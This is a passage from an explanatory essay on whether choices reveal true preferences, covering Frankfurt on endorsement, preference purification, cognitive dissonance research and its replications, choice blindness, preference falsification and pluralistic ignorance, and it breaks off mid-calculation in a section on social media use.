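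It is better to accept that he endorses abstinence, but to give his endorsement less weight as evidence of what is good for him. If we denied that he really endorses it, any observer who disliked a person's upbringing could overrule that person's considered views. What people endorse can also adapt to the few options they have, or to what they have already done. It is useful to check whether he would still disapprove after learning where his disapproval came from, and whether he can name what he is giving up. The celibate and the busy mother who feels a pang as she drives home can both name what they are giving up, which is some evidence that each has weighed the alternatives.

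### Standing on both sides

Unlike the unwilling addict, who has taken a side in his conflict, an ambivalent person is on both sides. The daughter may be ambivalent in this way if she thinks her duty is real and her resentment fair. Frankfurt thought such a person needs to become wholehearted by settling where she stands. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that this ideal treats ambivalence and conflict as defects, and recommends a humbler picture of the self as multiple and precarious. Frankfurt had partly allowed for this, since he thought ambivalence too common to be pathological except in extreme forms, but he still regarded inner harmony as the highest thing a person can hope for.

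Wholeheartedness doesn't seem necessary for a genuine value. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who depended on him, and leaving to join the Free French forces. He would probably have felt grief and guilt whichever he chose, and those feelings would be evidence that he cared about both. If values required an undivided will, his love for his mother would have stopped being one of his values when he came to care about his country too.

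Frankfurt could reply that the student may be wholehearted about each value separately, and that only the war makes them conflict. That describes the student fairly, but not someone who loves her mother and wishes she didn't. Even she may have a value, as Huck does, but her ambivalence can leave her without an endorsed preference about what to do.

The daughter may even approve of her resentment without approving of its influence. She might think her parents' remarks deserve her anger, but that anger is a poor basis for deciding how often to see them.

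### Measuring the wish to feel differently

Psychologists have measured something close to second-order conflict by asking people which attitudes they have and which they would like to have. *Wanting other attitudes* (DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues, 2014) reports six such studies. In one, 133 Stanford students rated exercise from negative to positive and then said whether they wanted a different attitude. Sixty-seven did, and 65 of them wanted to like exercise more.

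The researchers wanted to know whether this gap produced a feeling of conflict beyond what ordinary mixed feelings would produce. They asked each student how positive their positive reactions to exercise were (P) and how negative their negative ones were (N), both from 0 to 8, and measured mixed feelings as

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

A student with scores of 6 and 6 gets 6, and a student with 8 and 1 gets −2.5. The researchers also asked how much indecision, confusion or conflict the students felt. The further the attitude students wanted was from the one they had, the more conflict they reported, even after the researchers accounted for mixed feelings.

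In a second study, 105 Ohio State students answered questions about ten subjects, including abortion, Walmart and themselves. They wanted a different attitude in about 53% of cases, and the gap again predicted conflict. In a third study, with 122 students, the gap predicted conflict about safe sex even after accounting for disagreement with a romantic partner. Wheeler and DeMarree (2019) report in *Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies* that nearly half of people want a different attitude to the typical subject in their research. The share ranged from 16% for nudity to 77% for exams among students.

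These gaps were also associated with what people planned and wanted to know. Among 135 Stanford students and staff, liking exercise was a weaker predictor of how many days people intended to exercise if they wanted a different attitude towards it. Among 288 Texas Tech students, those with larger gaps in their attitudes to abortion were keener to learn more and to resolve any mixed feelings. Wheeler and DeMarree describe a separate experiment in which people who wanted to like coffee more asked for more sweeteners and creamers, apparently to make it easier to like. This fits Frankfurt's idea of wanting to want something.

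The evidence that the gap causes the conflict is weaker. When DeMarree and colleagues also accounted for people's actual attitudes, the gap no longer clearly predicted conflict in two of the later studies. In their one experiment, they asked 90 people online for their views on taxing junk food. They then falsely told some participants that people who shared their view had admirable qualities, and told the rest the same about people with a different view. The second group wanted to change their attitude more and reported more conflict, averaging 3.60 against 2.18 on a nine-point scale. But the results were about equally consistent with the conflict making people want a different attitude.

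This experiment also supports Watson's doubt about authority. A few flattering sentences about independent thinkers made people want a different opinion on a tax, so some second-order desires are evidently as shallow as any craving. The questionnaires can't separate these from deeper ones, and an attitude someone thinks she "ought" to have may be one her family wants for her. The studies show that many people want attitudes they don't have, but not that they endorse those attitudes.

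### Correcting people's mistakes

Behavioural economists, who study how real choices depart from standard theory, have tried to find people's true preferences by starting from their choices and removing the errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe the evidence that makes this approach attractive. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, but students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon. Neither a few minutes of ownership nor the time of day seems a good reason for such differences.

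Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", argue that people would often choose differently if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. They treat those hypothetical choices as showing what makes people better off by their own standards. Hausman calls correcting preferences in this way "preference purification".

Infante and colleagues object that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They test the idea on Joe in the cafeteria, who this time takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge doesn't determine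 how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If nothing else does, he has no ranking of the cake and the fruit. He still feels Joe's inclination to take the more prominent dish, and he makes no error of reasoning by following it.

An economist could insist that a perfectly rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner would then have to invent the missing part, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that Joe had wanted the invented part all along.

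The statistician Leonard Savage once corrected his own preferences about four gambles, which he later laid out as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. He saw from the table that these preferences conflicted with his own theory. Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference within either pair, and for tickets 1 to 11 gamble 1 is the same as gamble 3 and gamble 2 is the same as gamble 4, so he should prefer either both 1 and 3 or both 2 and 4. He asked himself whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He decided that he wouldn't, so he changed his mind in favour of gamble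 3 and felt he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues agree that Savage was entitled to change one of his preferences, but his theory didn't determine which one. Someone else might have studied the same table and given up the preference for gamble 1 instead. Savage ended with preferences he could accept, but that doesn't show he had them before he studied the table.

### Plans in place of single choices

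Hausman defended the idea that Joe might truly prefer fruit, and suggested experiments that present both options without bias. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that researchers often can't tell which presentation is unbiased. For some pairs of options, people choose one but put a higher price on the other, and neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the wrong test of what they prefer. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self wouldn't help either, since his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

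DesRoches agrees that single choices are a poor guide to true preferences, and looks for them instead in plans that rest on a commitment to a value. Suppose Joe will choose between cake and fruit 100 times. Each time, he wants cake now and fruit on the other 99 occasions. If he takes the cake every time, he will eat 100 slices, although even as he chooses he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit than 100 slices of cake. He therefore does better by his own standards, at every moment, if he sticks to a healthy plan.

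The plan can include a budget for some cake, and Joe may also depart from it for an unusually strong wish. DesRoches borrows a test for this from the philosopher David Gauthier. Joe should give in only if the wish is so strong that he would be willing to give in to every other wish of equal strength. His wish for cake at a wedding might pass this test, though a wish for a slice on an ordinary Tuesday would not. If it does pass, he can enjoy the wedding cake without having betrayed anything.

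This answers Infante and colleagues for people who have such a commitment, because the commitment persists when the display changes. DesRoches admits that it doesn't cover every choice. Even a firm commitment to health leaves much undecided, since no exact number of slices makes a healthy diet unhealthy. If Joe is also committed to enjoying life's small pleasures, his values may support several plans without ranking them. His commitment to health can show that 100 slices would be a mistake, but not whether he truly prefers five or ten.

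### Endorsement with gaps

People can endorse some preferences quite firmly without having a complete hidden ranking. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than they need to for identical electricity has made a mistake, because buyers plainly prefer the lower price. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest relying only on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant conditions change, and accepting that other pairs of options may have no ranking.

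The daughter may lean towards five visits after a kind phone call and towards three on the motorway home. But in both moods she may prefer making four visits gladly to making four resentfully, and want her parents to stop remarking on her job. Her brother can act on those two preferences by talking to their parents, but he has no similar basis for telling her that she really wants to visit more.

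A doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey to go on. Infante and colleagues think it can be reasonable to tidy such answers into a consistent ranking, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the patient secretly preferred.

The daughter can fill the gaps herself. If she settles on five visits after a month of thought, she may endorse that number completely from then on, even though nobody could have found the preference in her beforehand.

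## Cognitive dissonance: when behaviour changes the attitude

The daughter might also come to approve of her four visits without weighing anything up. She has made the drive for years although nobody forces her to, and it is unpleasant to keep choosing something she dislikes. She could relieve that discomfort by deciding that she quite likes going. Her approval would be sincere, but because the visits had produced it, it would be weak evidence that they had expressed one of her values.

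The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed a mechanism for this in 1957. His theory concerns cognitions, meaning beliefs, attitudes and pieces of knowledge about oneself. Two cognitions are inconsistent if they bear on each other and the opposite of one follows from the other. Festinger held that inconsistency causes discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that people try to reduce it. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues give an example in *Cognitive Dissonance*: Paul speaks out against animal cruelty at dinner parties while enjoying a medium-rare steak.

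Paul could reduce the dissonance in several ways. He could give up steak, or persuade himself that "ethical" meat does animals no real harm. He could tell himself that one man's dinner is too small to matter, or that his host chose the menu. He might blame his unease on the wine and see no reason to change anything. Researchers have mostly studied attitude change, but the theory doesn't predict which of these responses a person will have, so Paul could rely on excuses and eat steak for decades without ever coming to approve of it.

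Daryl Bem, another American psychologist, argued in the 1960s that behaviour can change attitudes without any discomfort. He thought people often learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they do and the circumstances. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may answer that he supposes so, since he is always eating it. On this account, known as self-perception theory, the daughter would read her diary much as an economist would and conclude that she prefers four visits. Asking her what she wants would then provide no evidence beyond the diary, because she would have based her answer on it.

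Bem's account seems most plausible for people who start with no clear view, like the man with the bread. The daughter can't easily overlook her guilt and resentment, so Festinger's theory probably fits her better.

### A dollar for a lie

In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students a boring task and then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those paid $20, which surprised psychologists who expected bigger rewards to have bigger effects.

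Festinger argued that $20 is a good enough reason to lie, so the better-paid students could go on thinking the task was dull. A dollar is a poor excuse, and the students who had lied for it reduced the inconsistency between what they had said and what they thought by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad. Bem could explain the same result without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. We learn little about a man's opinion when he praises a task for $20, but if he praises it for $1, he may well mean it. Bem thought the students inferred their own opinions in the same way.

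Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. In the usual version, students write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. The experimenter reminds some students that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. Students who were told to write can use the order as an excuse, so dissonance theory predicts that those who felt free will change their attitudes more. Psychologists call this design induced compliance, and some have recently tried it on the language model GPT-4o.

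Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper used it in 1983 with 30 students, who wrote about banning alcohol on campus. The effect was very large, with a Cohen's d of 2.40. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 2.40 puts the average member of one group above 99% of the other group. But each group had only ten students.

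In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version of this experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and analysed the answers of 3,822. Most of the people they excluded had guessed the purpose of the study or didn't expect to be at the same university the next year.

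In nearly all the laboratories, the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, which they believed would go to a university committee. Some wrote in favour of the policy after a reminder that the choice was completely up to them, and others because the experimenter told them to begin. The rest were free to refuse and wrote about other topics the committee might consider.

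| What students wrote | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the policy, by choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| For the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| On other topics, by choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel much freer, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Between the two groups that wrote for the policy, d was −0.03 for support afterwards and 0.017 for the change in support. But students who argued for the policy by choice ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote on other topics, with a d of 0.26 for support afterwards and 0.31 for the change.

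Earlier experimenters usually excluded students who refused to write or who included arguments for their real opinion. Excluding them tends to remove the people with the firmest views, who are the least likely to change them. Vaidis and colleagues kept these students in their main analysis and found the same pattern without them.

The effect that did appear was small. Ratings of the policy rose by about one point among students who argued for it, but they also rose by almost half a point among students who wrote about something else, so arguing for the policy accounts for only about half a point on a nine-point scale. Afterwards, the students who had argued for it still rated it at about 2.6, far below the midpoint of 5, so they disliked higher fees slightly less but did not endorse them.

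It is also unclear why the students changed their attitudes at all. Festinger's original theory required only an inconsistency, and students who argued for the policy reported more discomfort and conflict than the others. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against Bem's self-perception theory, which involves no discomfort. The lack of any effect of choice is also hard for Bem's theory to explain, since an outsider would learn less about a student's opinion from an essay she was told to write than from one she chose to write.

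But the discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change. Among students who argued for the policy by choice, those who felt more conflicted supported it less. Perhaps the firmest opponents hated writing the essay and didn't change their minds. A simpler explanation for the change is self-persuasion. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find that some are quite good, and changing her mind for that reason needn't involve rationalising. Vaidis and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out.

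### Was it a fair test?

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones thought the replication hadn't created a proper low-choice group. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) report this argument in *When Replication Fails* and reply to it for the replication team. Students in the low-choice group, who were instructed to write their essays, rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale. If they felt moderately free, they may also have experienced dissonance, and both groups would then have changed their attitudes. The Harmon-Joneses also suspected that other features of the study had affected the result, including pandemic precautions, the length of the essays and an unrelated task that students did first.

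Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which people in the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers had still taken their results as support for the theory. Nobody has established how free a person must feel before dissonance begins. Sleegers and colleagues also pointed out that if a short task beforehand can remove the effect, dissonance should be rare in ordinary life, where people have almost always just been doing something else. This last reply is particularly relevant to the daughter, who fits her visits between work and laundry.

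Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using how free each student had felt instead of what the experimenter had told them. Students who argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported high freedom of choice. This fits the old theory, but Sleegers and colleagues suggest another explanation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel less free while arguing for them and be harder to persuade, so her feeling of freedom need not have affected her attitude.

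The earlier studies were too small to settle the dispute. Sleegers and colleagues collected about a hundred essay experiments, and half had fewer than 14 people per group. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology takes about 86 per group, and none of the earlier experiments had that many. Raising students' sense of freedom by two points on a nine-point scale had no measurable effect on their attitudes, though a stricter order might have produced the predicted difference. Choice is therefore at best a much less dependable influence than textbooks have claimed.

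Archival research has also cast doubt on the most famous story about dissonance. In 1954, Dorothy Martin predicted a catastrophic flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger and two colleagues reported that when neither came, the believers became more committed and began seeking converts. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed papers to argue instead that Martin took back her prediction, the group broke up and its efforts to convert people stopped.

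Giving up a belief also restores consistency, so Festinger's theory could accommodate Kelly's version too. But a theory that allows for both doubling down and giving up doesn't help us predict what the daughter will do. The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reports that, outside the laboratory, military conscripts don't generally come to justify their service in the way the theory predicts, and harsher initiations don't make student fraternities more united. If people reliably came to value whatever they had put up with, we would expect to see it in these groups.

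### Two records with the same rating

Another line of research is closer to everyday life because people choose between things they like. In the design Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. According to dissonance theory, any fault in the chosen item or merit in the rejected one is inconsistent with the choice, and people remove the inconsistency by adjusting how much they like the two items.

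For half a century this looked like good evidence that choosing creates preferences. Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same spreading can appear when nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so a person may already prefer one of two items she rated the same, and her choice reveals which.

Suppose a woman rates two records at 7, although a perfect measurement of her liking would give 6.6 for one and 7.4 for the other. She chooses the better one. When she rates them again, random errors may push either rating up or down, but over many such cases the ratings will average 7.4 and 6.6. The researcher adds the chosen record's rise to the rejected record's fall:

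(7.4 − 7) + (7 − 6.6) = 0.8

The spread is 0.8, though she likes both records as much as before. If she picked the better record only 80% of the time, the average spread would be 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.48. It would be zero only if she chose at random.

The same mistake affected an experiment with four-year-olds, who first chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally and then between the rejected sticker and a third one. They picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made the children like it less. But there are six ways to rank stickers A, B and C, and a child who takes A over B has probably ruled out three of them. Of the remaining rankings (ABC, ACB and CAB), only ABC puts B above C. If each is equally likely, children whose preferences never changed would choose B about 33% of the time.

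Chen and Risen measured the artefact directly by having 80 people at the University of Chicago rank fifteen art prints twice. One group chose between their seventh and ninth prints before the second ranking, and the other group chose after it. The second group also showed spreading in favour of the print they would later pick, which their choice can't have caused because they hadn't made it yet.

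In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the experiment with artificial participants whose preferences never changed. They ran it 10,000 times and found clear spreading after difficult choices but hardly any after easy ones. Dissonance theory makes the same prediction, because people have little to regret when they choose a good record over a bad one. Random error can therefore produce a pattern that researchers had been treating as a sign of dissonance.

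Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found a mistake in Chen and Risen's claimed proof that the artefact always produces positive spreading. The spreading can also be negative if the first ratings differ. Suppose the woman first rates the records at 6 and 8, while their true values are 6.5 and 7.5. If she chooses the better one, the gap between the ratings will on average shrink from 2 to 1, giving a spread of −1. The proof assumed that the gap would on average stay the same, but a large gap is often partly due to error and tends to shrink when people rate again.

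Alós-Ferrer and Shi also proved that the artefact produces positive spreading when the first ratings are equal, so the example with two ratings of 7 still holds. They argue that the older studies remain informative taken together, because a pure artefact should sometimes have produced negative spreading, and researchers consistently reported positive results. This is only modest reassurance, because experimenters usually chose items with similar ratings, where the artefact tends to be positive, and they may not have published negative results.

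Newer experiments that avoid the problem are better evidence. In one, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second, but the screen showed only meaningless strings of letters. Their choices couldn't reveal any existing preference, but they still came to like the destinations they believed they had chosen.

Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and estimated d at 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They estimated d at 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and found no evidence that publication bias explained the effect.

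So choosing something does seem to make people like it more. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that a random person who has made a choice will show more spreading than a random person from a comparison group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It is less clear how long this lasts. Tali Sharot and colleagues tested people again after three years, but Izuma and Murayama note that Sharot's team didn't report a significant difference from the control condition at that point.

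### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues found that people will explain choices they never made. In an experiment published in 2005, they showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time they explained why they had picked a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only that face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

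In 2012, they and Thomas Strandberg did something similar with a questionnaire on moral issues. After people had marked how far they agreed with each statement, the researchers secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When people went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. Some may have gone along out of politeness or because they trusted the sheet of paper, but they still had no difficulty finding arguments.

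The busy mother would defend her arrangement if anyone asked, but these results make that a weaker way to distinguish her from the daughter. If a colleague asked, the daughter might defend her four visits just as fluently, although she never decided on them. The mother's pang as she drives home is better evidence than her defence, because someone who had only talked herself into the arrangement would probably also have come to think less of the visits she gave up.

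Choice blindness can also change what people choose later. In another experiment by Johansson's group, people who had received a face they hadn't chosen were more likely to pick that face when they saw the same pair again. Chen and Risen's artefact can't easily explain this, because the original choice suggested that they preferred the other face. Izuma and Murayama count this group's work among the well-designed studies showing that choices change preferences.

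Psychologists call a preference constructed if a person forms it while choosing or answering a question instead of having it beforehand. A constructed preference can be orderly even if its starting point was arbitrary. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered much more, but nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines. Later researchers have often found weaker effects of arbitrary prices. Still, the daughter's pattern could have begun just as arbitrarily, with a month that happened to have four Sundays, and she may since have built a consistent set of opinions around it.

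### When the old wishes remain

Choosing seems to change preferences mostly in small ways. The experiments slightly shifted people's preferences between records they liked about equally, or made them slightly less hostile to higher fees. They don't show that someone can come to value a thing she strongly dislikes just by doing it. But they lasted only minutes or hours, and we don't know whether hundreds of Sunday lunches would change someone's attitude more or just make the lunches more familiar.

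Even a modest dissonance effect makes later approval of a behaviour weaker evidence that a person valued it from the start. In an invented example, 100 people have visited their parents four times a month for years, and 50 of them valued the arrangement from the start and still approve of it. If none of the other 50 came to approve, everyone who approves now valued it all along. If 20 of the other 50 have talked themselves into approving, 70 people approve now, and only 50 of those, or 71%, valued it from the start. Nobody knows the real numbers. The 20 converts may endorse their visits as sincerely as the original 50 do, and on some theories of endorsement it doesn't matter how they got there. Their approval is misleading only as evidence about the years before they converted.

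For the daughter, it also matters whether a new liking replaces her old wishes or is added to them. Suppose she reduces her discomfort by deciding that four visits are about right. In the spring model, this adds a third pull, towards four, with a strength of 2, while duty still pulls towards ten with a strength of 1 and resentment still pulls towards two. She keeps making four visits and now has a reason to approve of them, but the strain is the same.

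If her parents then apologise and her resentment disappears, she settles where

1(10 − x) + 2(4 − x) = 0

which gives six visits instead of ten. Rationalising the compromise would have made it harder to leave after its original cause had gone.

Dissonance ends the compromise only if it weakens the old pulls. For example, she might come to believe that grown children don't owe their parents more than a weekly lunch, and that the remarks about her job are just her mother's way of showing interest. If both pulls disappeared and only her liking for four remained, she would have a settled taste.

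Festinger expected people to change whichever cognition resists change least. A belief about how many visits are enough is fairly easy to change if nobody challenges it. The daughter's resentment is harder to argue away, because she hears another remark about her job every Sunday, and her brother reminds her of her duty by asking when she is next going. She also has the excuse that she goes only because her mother would be hurt if she didn't. As long as she believes this, she is like the students who lied for $20, and in Festinger's theory she can keep visiting without learning to like it. The replication gives some reason to doubt that such excuses prevent attitude change so well, since the students who wrote on instruction changed their attitudes as much as those who felt free. But the most conflicted essay writers were also the least favourable to higher fees, so it wouldn't be surprising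 if she still resented the visits ten years from now.

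## Social pressure and limited options

The daughter's guilt and resentment are both her own feelings, but pressure from other people can also keep behaviour steady. Suppose she no longer feels guilty and would happily make two visits a month, but her brother would be furious and complain to the whole family if she did. She still makes four to keep the peace. Her diary looks the same as before, but her brother's anger has replaced her guilt as one of the two pressures on how often she visits.

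Even without social disapproval, a choice can be a compromise if the available options are bad. Stafford retells an example from Tom Slee's book *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart*, in which a man falls down a deep well in remote country and his friend offers to throw him a rope for $1,000,000. If the man pays, he prefers paying to dying, but he would rather have had the rope for free.

In the other, a woman would pay $14,000 for a reliable used car but only $10,000 for one with hidden faults. The owners know which kind they have and want at least those prices, but she can't tell the cars apart. If half of them are reliable, she might offer $12,000. No owner of a reliable car would accept that, so only faulty cars would be for sale at that price. She therefore offers $10,000 and buys a car she didn't want. She could do this every five years for the rest of her life, even though people in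 her town would sell her a reliable car for the $14,000 she is willing to pay.

### Ten silent objectors

The economist Timur Kuran studied preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of social pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) defined a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. In his model, a person deciding what to say in public considers her reputation and her integrity. Expressing a view helps her reputation more when more people openly share it, but pretending to hold a view is unpleasant. She ignores whether speaking up would change anything, since one voice hardly ever does.

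Suppose ten people work in an office where everyone stays until eight in the evening. All ten privately dislike this, but each would object only after a certain number of the others had. These numbers, called thresholds, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody objects, because even the two people with a threshold of 1 are waiting for someone else to go first.

Then one of those two gets a job offer elsewhere and has less to lose, so her threshold falls from 1 to 0. She objects, which is enough for the other person with a threshold of 1. Two objectors are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, three for the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until all ten have objected. This could happen in an afternoon without anyone changing their opinion of the late evenings.

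An observer who counted objections before the job offer would have found none, the same as in an office where all ten people loved working late. The count also would not have shown how close the office was to changing. If the other bold colleague had been waiting for two people instead of one, the protest would have ended with a single objector. Thresholds don't measure dislike either. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) notes that people may have high thresholds because they are especially vulnerable to social pressure. The woman who waits for nine others may hate the late evenings most but have the largest mortgage.

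The final protest also doesn't prove that everyone had disliked the practice. If the tenth person had enjoyed the quiet evenings, he might still have objected once his nine colleagues had, to avoid being the odd one out. Kuran's model allows for this. He notes that many of the Shah of Iran's supporters joined Ayatollah Khomeini's side in 1978 and 1979 as the Shah's defeat became more likely, and argues that those with the strongest private preference for the Shah held out longest.

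Kuran used the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that Iran was an island of stability. Even Khomeini told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran later gave a similar account of Eastern Europe in 1989, where people hid their dislike of their governments and so misled each other about the chances of an uprising.

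The surprise fits his theory, but it would also fit a rapid change in what people privately wanted. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from the historical record, because few people could safely say what they thought beforehand, and many had reasons afterwards to exaggerate their earlier opposition. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, adds that commentators left out important things when they used simple threshold models to explain the Arab Spring. Studies that ask people for their views in private, while the public pattern is still in place, are better evidence.

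### Wrong about the neighbours

Some of those studies concern pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. Each person in the office might think the other nine like working late.

Student drinking is a well-known example. In 1986, Perkins and Berkowitz asked students to choose the statement about drinking closest to their own view. Almost two-thirds chose a moderate one, that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements, but over 60% thought one of those two described the general attitude on campus. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than both the average student and their own friends.

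Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested whether students would drink differently after learning that they overestimate each other's comfort with drinking. They held one-hour discussions with 452 new students at Princeton. Some groups discussed the evidence for this mistake, while others discussed how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, students who had discussed the mistake reported drinking significantly less than the others. This suggests that some of the drinking had depended on a false belief about other students. But the researchers relied on a subsample of students to report their own drinking, and those who had learned that heavy drinking was less popular than it seemed had a new reason to under-report it.

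Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, had evidence beyond self-reports. They studied Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. In a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home. Anyone who inferred the men's preferences from that figure would have concluded that nearly all of them opposed their wives working outside the home.

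Researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and met them in groups of 30 from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered the men a reward for guessing how many others in their group had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. At the end, each man could take an online gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching app. About 32% of the informed men chose the app, compared with 23% of the others. When the researchers phoned three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. About 6% said their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1% of the others. The study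 was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work.

The men might have said they approved only because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check this, the researchers gave half of another 1,500 men lists of opinions and asked each man only how many he agreed with. Some lists included the statement about women working and others didn't, so the researchers could estimate support from the difference in the average totals without any man having to reveal his view. The estimate was 80%, close to the 82% who agreed openly.

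Mistaken beliefs about the neighbours don't explain everything, since more than two-thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. Some may have approved of women working in general but not wanted it for their own families. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women working, but reports markedly different patterns for questions about how their work affects the family.

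The husbands' choices also don't show what their wives wanted. In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the malls. When the company told women beforehand that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home, about 33% chose them. The first group's choices alone would have overstated how attractive working from home was to women who knew what the men thought.

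### Paying for everyone to leave

Accurate information might be enough to change behaviour in the office, because everyone there would be happy to go home earlier. In other cases, people could know exactly what everyone else wants and still be stuck. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram.

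The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to leave a platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the student would need if they had also asked all the other participating students at the same university to leave in exchange for money. Finally, they asked about a plan in which the student and all these others would leave together.

| What would happen for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
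|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after the others have had an offer to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Among students, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave the platform. Yet the platforms look very good for students by the usual economic measure, which is how much a student would have to be paid to leave while others stay.

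The answers are consistent if being left out is costly. Suppose a month in which nobody on campus uses TikTok is worth 0 to the average user. She would pay $24 for such a month, so a month on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24. She would need another $55 to leave alone, so a month as the only one off TikTok is worth

−24 − 55 = −79

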